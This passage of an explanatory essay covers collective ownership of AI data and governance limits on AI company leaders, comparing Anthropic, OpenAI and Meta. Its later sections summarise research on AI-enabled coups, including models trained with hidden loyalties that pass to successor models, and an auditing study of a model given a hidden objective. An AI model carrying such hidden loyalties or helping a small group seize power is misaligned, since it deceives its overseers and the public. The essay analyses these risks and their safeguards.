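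Authors and publishers have more experience of charging for access. The American Society of Composers, Authors and Publishers (ASCAP) licenses public performances of its members' music, so a bar can pay one fee for the whole catalogue. In 2024 it had more than a million members and collected about $1.8 billion. But its size brought it into conflict with competition law, and since 1941 a settlement with the US government has required it to license anyone who asks. If ASCAP and a licensee can't agree on a price, a court can set one. ASCAP therefore lacks the clinics' main source of strength, the power to withhold access, though it still earns a lot of money.

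ASCAP can collect fees because the law clearly requires permission to perform a song in public. The law is less clear on whether AI developers need permission to train on a book. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 per book, to settle authors' claims that it had downloaded pirated copies. The judge had already ruled that training on books the company had bought was lawful. The authors had a strong claim about past piracy, but under that ruling they would have little leverage over a developer that buys one copy of each book. A licensing group for authors would then have to offer something developers can't buy in a shop, such as unpublished drafts or well-organised archives.

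### Free download and shared decisions

Garrido-Merchán's taxonomy describes these groups by the resources they hold in common (data, compute, models, tests and technical knowledge, or energy) and how they govern them. Its questions about governance come from Ostrom's work and include who belongs to the group, who can change its rules and what happens to members who break them.

He uses BLOOM as his main example of a collectively governed model. Researchers trained its 176 billion weights on a national supercomputer, with computing time from a public grant. Anyone could then download the model, but the researchers had decided what to build.

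| Arrangement | Who may use it? | Who decides how it develops? |
|---|---|---|
| A company's open-weight model | Anyone who accepts the licence | The company |
| BLOOM | Anyone who accepts the licence | The researchers who took part |
| Te Hiku's tools | People who sign its agreement | Te Hiku, which answers to five tribes |
| A data cooperative | Members and their customers | The members |

A community can therefore share decisions about a model that outsiders are not allowed to use. BLOOM is free to download, and its builders made decisions about it together, but their project lasted only one year. Someone who downloads BLOOM today gets no vote on a successor.

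Garrido-Merchán argues that a group that shares only one resource remains vulnerable because outsiders can still restrict the others. Stanford Social Innovation Review published a stronger version of this argument, that workers, communities and cooperatives must own AI's infrastructure at every layer instead of renting it. Owning every layer would be expensive for a group of clinics, which can rent chips from many companies. The group should own whatever it couldn't replace, which usually means the data, the test set and a copy of the weights.

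### Why successful data intermediaries are rare

Prewitt gives several reasons for the lack of major successes. Many projects act as brokers for individuals who each set their own terms, so the projects can't threaten to withhold everyone's data at once. The law rarely provides a ready-made legal form for groups that want to bargain collectively. And many intermediaries protect data that companies can already get elsewhere, so they have nothing unusual to sell.

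The money is also small once the group divides it up. The clinics have about 6.3 million appointments a year. If $5 million bought one year of records, that would be about 79 cents per appointment, before paying for lawyers, security and data cleaning. Few patients would read a consent form for that amount. The clinics would probably do better to spend the money on something patients notice, such as shorter waits, and to let patients vote on the choice.

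Members may also take the benefits without doing their share of the work. A clinic could send incomplete records and still collect $50,000. Garrido-Merchán notes that federated groups can usually only expel a member who behaves badly, which is too severe for a first offence and makes the group lose that member's data. The clinics could start with smaller penalties, such as withholding part of a payment until the missing records arrive.

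A large public body would avoid some of these problems. Prewitt imagines a national hospital system that puts all of its medical data under one intermediary, builds a leading medical AI and shares the income with citizens. The system would have unusual data and no separate members who could defect. But patients could hardly switch to another national system if they disliked its decisions, so they would need a real say in who runs it.

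### When to open the data

Prewitt's strategy is to make models as open as possible while keeping valuable data closed. Closed data gives the group something to bargain with, but it makes the group's models harder for outsiders to check. A hospital outside the group may also have to wait years for a discovery that could have helped its patients.

The usual argument for opening data is that copying it doesn't use it up. Prewitt replies that data also contains information whose value goes mainly to whoever acts on it first, and that AI makes this information easier to extract. Te Hiku Media's *Papa Reo API Kaitiakitanga License* makes a similar point, saying that most Indigenous people may lack the resources to benefit from publicly available tools and data. If everyone gets the recordings at the same time, the company with the most engineers and chips will probably profit first.

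Some people think such data should not be sold at all. Hill (2026), in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge*, reports on Amber Craig, a technologist who regards Māori data as a living treasure to look after rather than own and wants it to stay in Māori hands. For a community whose language the state once suppressed, this is a stronger reason to keep data closed than the hope of a better price. The clinics have a weaker case for doing so, since withholding medical findings could lead to deaths.

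Both groups can set different terms for different users. Te Hiku gives priority to Indigenous communities that want to use its work, and offers a guide to writing similar licences, according to Te Hiku Media's *Data Sovereignty and the Kaitiakitanga License*. The clinics could charge companies but let university researchers use their records for free on a secure server. They would lose little income, because most of the researchers couldn't have paid the commercial price. They could also immediately publish any finding that affects patients' safety, and open records to more researchers after three years, when buyers would mostly be paying for newer ones.

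## Limiting what an AI company's leaders can decide alone

The clinics can make an AI company pay for their records, but the company's leaders still decide what to do with the resulting model. A billion people may use that model while a few executives decide who gets the next one, or keep it for the company's own use. Companies can limit what their leaders can decide alone in several ways, which differ in who can enforce the limit and who can remove it.

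| Limit | Who can enforce it? | Who can change it? | What can investors do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-benefit status | Shareholders with enough stock, in court | Shareholders, by vote | Press the company to drop it |
| Control by a trust or non-profit | Trustees or the non-profit's directors | Whoever the charter and trust agreement name | Withhold money until the terms change |
| Board approval of releases | The directors | The board | Replace directors, if they have the votes |
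| Votes for employees | Employees | Shareholders, under the charter | Offer employees a profitable deal |
| Ownership by users | Users | Users | Offer to buy them out |
| Pledges to share profits | Nobody, unless the pledge is legally binding | Whoever made it | Very little |
| Outside audits | The auditor, by publishing or resigning | The company, when the contract ends | Press for shorter tests |
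| Published limits on a model | The company | The company | Press for exceptions for big customers |

### Public-benefit status

OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, which must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public.

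Delaware law lets shareholders sue directors who ignore this balance, but only if they own at least 2% of the stock or, in a listed company, at least $2 million worth if that is less. Other people the company affects cannot sue on this ground. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* likewise criticizes the status for letting directors consider the public without making them accountable to it.

A majority of shareholders' votes can end a company's status as a public benefit corporation unless its charter requires more. Investors can also pressure a company not to adopt the status. Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code* reports that Etsy, an online marketplace, gave up its plans to do so under such pressure. Investors can also pay less for the shares, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested some might do with Anthropic's.

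### How 13% of the shares can carry 60% of the votes

Suppose a founder owns 13 of a company's 100 shares. Each of the founder's shares carries ten votes and every other share carries one. The founder has 130 votes and everyone else has 87, so the founder has 130 ÷ 217, or about 60%. In general,

founder's share of the votes = 10s ÷ (10s + 1 − s)

where s is the fraction of shares the founder owns. The founder has a majority whenever s is more than 1/11, or about 9.1%.

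Meta's figures are very similar. Its 2025 proxy statement to shareholders listed about 343 million ten-vote shares, nearly all of them Zuckerberg's, and about 2.18 billion one-vote shares. He therefore had about 13.6% of the shares and 61% of the votes. Weinberg and Pau (2026), in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, reported in August that he still had over half of the votes with less than 15% of the shares. Meta would have to issue about 1.25 billion new one-vote shares to reduce his share of the votes to half.

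### Anthropic's founders and its trust

Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026. It has five classes of shares, which separate voting rights from rights to profits more completely than Meta's do.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of the general vote between them | Yes |
| F | A company owned by seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
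| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects four of the seven directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

Class F is a single share that Anthropic can't dilute by issuing more stock. The founders decide by majority how to vote it, so any four of them control the general vote, as Wise points out in *Anthropic IPO Live* (2026). If the founders can't agree, the share's votes follow the split among Class A shares, according to Lichtenberg in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). The share lapses if fewer than three founders remain in the group for 90 days.

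The founders' share decides the election of three directors, and the trust elects the other four. One of the trust's seats needs an extra approval, according to Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026). The trustees choose their own successors for one-year terms, which they can renew without limit, but they must notify the board's nominating committee before appointing anyone. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and a co-founder, sits on that committee.

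A majority of board seats is useful only if the trust fills them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, found in early October that one of the trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders. Under the charter in force then, the chief executive could break a tie.

The trust is also a weaker check on the founders than on other shareholders. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the October filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and adds that it looks like a body for good corporate governance, not AI safety. Its four current members come from global health, national security, central banking and physics. They have no authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really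 control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To stop a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, which might take longer than the release.

It is also unclear who can hold the trustees to account. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) explains that the trust serves a purpose rather than particular people, so it has no ordinary beneficiary who could sue careless trustees. The trust agreement might name someone else who can sue, but loops found that neither it nor a related voting agreement was public. Publishing both would be an easy improvement.

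Anthropic's structure gives outside shareholders very little power, but the company still needs money. Zinner reports about $900 billion in long-term commitments, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. Of this, $70.7 billion is due within a year of September 30, which is about 60% of the $117 billion Anthropic expected to keep from its share sales. Some suppliers hold non-voting shares, but their contracts govern when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it doesn't pay rent. Zinner found no sign that they have used these rights to influence the company. Even so, directors who wanted to delay a profitable model would have to consider these payment commitments.

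### The OpenAI Foundation and Meta's board

When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation received about 26% of the operating company and the right to appoint and remove all of its directors. The foundation's safety committee can halt a release. The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated these terms and can go to court if the foundation neglects its charitable purpose. Anthropic's trust doesn't appear to have an outside enforcer like this.

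But at the time of the reorganisation, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the operating company's board, so the foundation could hardly be an independent check on the company.

Meta's promise of board review, which Axios reported, is much weaker, because reviewing a release isn't the same as being able to stop it. Zuckerberg also has enough votes to replace any director who disagrees with him, and the board could change the process later.

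| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses most directors? | The trust | The foundation | Zuckerberg |
| Which body checks releases? | The board, which has a safety and risk committee | The foundation's safety committee | Independent directors |
| Who could weaken the check? | The founders and employees together | The foundation's directors, subject to the attorneys general | Zuckerberg |

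On paper, OpenAI has the strongest arrangement for stopping a particular release, because it gives that power to a named committee. Meta's arrangement depends almost entirely on Zuckerberg's willingness to be overruled.

### Votes for employees and users, and pledges of money

Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, gave its employees shares that carry ten votes each when it went public in 2021, so they can outvote everyone else with about 9.1% of the shares. Employees of an AI lab know what it is doing long before outsiders do. But the Collective Intelligence Project warns that they may not act in the public interest when they stand to make a lot of money.

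Users could own a company too. Visa began as a cooperative of the banks that used its payment network, although it later became investor-owned, and local newspapers formed the Associated Press as a cooperative. Users would find it harder to own an AI lab because it needs so much capital, but they could still have a seat on the board. Another option is a golden share, which lets an outside organisation block specified actions, such as abandoning the company's mission, without running the business.

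Pledges to give away equity spread money but usually not control. Each of the seven Anthropic founders who share the Class F vote has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. They own about 240 million shares each, so the pledges were worth about $17 billion per founder, or $120 billion in total, at the November 20 closing price of $88.91. Anthropic also put shares worth about $75 billion at that price into a Public Benefit Fund. But the fund's shares carry no general vote, and the founders keep their 50.1% of the vote however much they give away.

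### How a small group could seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a report from the research group Forethought, that the danger goes well beyond companies. Anyone seizing a country has always needed soldiers to obey orders, officials to carry them out and workers to keep the economy running, so a coup can fail if enough of them refuse. Advanced AI could do these jobs instead.

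AI could also make a plot easier to hide. Suppose it requires 50 people, each with a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. If AI does enough of the work that only five people have to know, the chance rises to 77%.

The report describes three ways AI could give a small group this advantage:

- **Loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or a company replaces staff with AI systems that obey only that person. The systems' loyalty may be no secret.
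- **Hidden loyalty.** Somebody trains a model to serve them while it appears to serve everyone. If the model helps build later models, it could pass the loyalty on to them, and some of those might end up in the armed forces.
- **Exclusive access.** A few people use much more capable AI than anyone else has to plan strategy, break into computers or design weapons. A lab's executives could do this without releasing the model.

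A group with such an advantage might take over the existing armed forces or build forces of its own. An elected leader might instead use the advantage to gradually weaken courts, elections and opponents.

The argument holds only if AI can replace many skilled people and has enough machines or military systems to control. The group must also get its AI into important institutions before others notice or catch up. These conditions may never all hold, but by the time they did, it would be late to start designing safeguards.

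Wide access to models makes exclusive access less likely, but a popular model with a hidden loyalty would carry that loyalty into every organisation that used it. Open weights would let more people look for the loyalty, though they might not find it.

### Safeguards against hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want developers to write rules against helping with coups and apply them to their own leaders. Outside auditors would check models for hidden loyalties, and security systems would prevent anyone from secretly altering a model. Developers would also publish what their models can do and how they use their compute. They would share powerful abilities with several independent groups so that no group had them alone. Governments would buy military AI from more than one developer.

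Labs have made the most progress on written rules. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, says the model must never help a person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, and should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately even if Anthropic asks. But the constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, and anyone with the weights could train a copy to ignore it, so it constrains the company's own staff least.

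Auditors can find a model's hidden aims if they have enough access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only question the model as a customer would, failed. The result supports giving outside auditors access to weights and training data. But the teams knew there was something to find, and the people who trained the model weren't trying to defeat an audit.

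According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic is willing to host outside evaluators inside the company without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic's trust has a right to be notified before the company transfers a sufficiently capable model, loops found. Both measures would let someone outside management see what is happening, but neither stops staff from using an unreleased model. Restricted-access programmes usually give outsiders a model only after the lab has used it.

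Sharing the strongest abilities also conflicts with preventing misuse. If a model helps make biological weapons, a lab can't give it to many groups just so that its executives aren't the only people who have it. The lab could instead require people from different organisations to approve sensitive uses, and keep records that its executives can't delete.

### Letters and resignations

Staff provide some protection against misuse of power by a lab's leaders because the lab can't operate without them, but AI might remove that protection. At OpenAI, staff used this power to defeat another check on leaders, the non-profit's board. The board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, and more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Many employees expected to sell valuable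 shares soon, so their letter wasn't a neutral judgement on who should run the company.

Resignations have achieved narrower changes. After several safety researchers left OpenAI in May 2024, reporters revealed that departing employees risked losing their shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped these terms and released former employees from them. Employees who resign can warn the public, but they leave the company with fewer internal critics who know its work.

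The largest recent letter is *Pacing the Frontier*, published in July 2026. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 1,324 signatories from frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to deliberately pace automated AI development. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed, so the letter was not a staff protest against their leaders.

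The letter also did not commit any employer to slow down. Mowshowitz found that Anthropic's October filing ruled out most forms of pacing unless the whole industry took part. Amodei's November pause on general releases went a little further, but Anthropic could end it without asking the signatories.

Staff may also lose this influence as AI does more of their work. Willison notes that Anthropic already produces 80% of its code with its own coding tool. A threat to leave matters less if the remaining employees can run the company with AI. Votes like those attached to Anthropic's Class E shares might last longer than the threat to leave, but they cover only certain matters, and the company decides whom it employs. Employees who want stronger protections should ask for them while their employers still need them.

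### Anthropic and the Department of War

A dispute with the US Department of War, formerly the Defense Department, seriously tested Anthropic's limits on military use of Claude in early 2026. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but the company refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Amodei rejected a final demand in February. President Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, took action against the company.

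Hegseth used two supply-chain laws to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*. The designation threatened Anthropic's government contract, which was worth up to $200 million, and might also have forced military contractors to stop using Claude. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* reports that a court ruled on August 27 that the designation was unlawful retaliation.

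Anthropic kept its limits and won an important ruling, but this took six months. Few small companies could survive six months without the customers who stayed away because they feared the government's reaction. Anthropic could, and its contract was worth only about 1% of the $16.8 billion in third-quarter revenue that Mowshowitz reports.

Anthropic's limits didn't keep AI out of the department. OpenAI announced an agreement with the department on the day of Hegseth's deadline and said it included similar limits. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. Within days OpenAI added clearer language against domestic surveillance, but Caitlin Kalinowski, who led its robotics work, still resigned over the deal. A company can refuse to let its own model be used for a particular purpose, but a government can still use AI for that purpose unless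 every other capable supplier refuses too, along with anyone able to run an open model for it.

Courts also can't protect every limit. A ruling against retaliation doesn't oblige a government to buy from the company, and Congress could pass a law that overrides the company's terms. Officials can also act quickly, before a court rules, as the June order that shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shows.

### Would these rules hold when the stakes are highest?

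The obvious objection to all of these measures is that a company will break its own rules when it has most to gain. If breaking a promise would cost a lab $10 billion in lost business, the lab won't break it to gain $1 billion, but it might to gain $500 billion. A leader who expected to gain permanent control of a country might not care about lost business at all. Competitive pressure can also lead people with good intentions to break the rules, because they may believe that a worse rival will win if they hold back.

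Google and Anthropic have both dropped commitments without needing an outsider's permission. Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons, after thousands of employees protested against a military project. It dropped the promise in 2025. In February 2026, the month it defied the Department of War, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to unilaterally pause training if its safeguards were inadequate.

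The Department of War dispute partly answers this objection, since Anthropic kept a limit at real cost. But it still had other customers and rising revenue, and it didn't have to choose between its rules and control of a decisive technology. Its behaviour is better evidence of how a company acts under ordinary commercial pressure than of how it would act during an attempted coup.

Some rules take power away from executives before a crisis. For example, if running an unreleased model at full scale requires two keys and an outside organisation holds one, an executive can't change the rule alone when it becomes inconvenient. The executive would have to steal the key, persuade its holder or build another system, all of which take time and may alert someone. A two-key rule works only if the executive can't order engineers to remove it from the software, so the outside organisation should also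 control or inspect the machines.

Clear rules also help other people act together. An engineer who sees a colleague training a model on secret instructions may hesitate to object if each project has its own exceptions. If company policy requires two signatures and an entry in the auditor's log for every change to a model's training, a missing entry is a reason to refuse and tell the directors. A public company that lies about these controls also risks shareholder lawsuits and regulatory action.

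The rules most likely to last are therefore those that somebody outside management can enforce and that management can't quietly change. Of the existing arrangements, the attorneys general's power over the OpenAI Foundation comes closest to meeting this standard, and Meta's board review is furthest from it. Even the best rules work only if courts, police and armed forces are still willing to enforce the law against the company's leaders.
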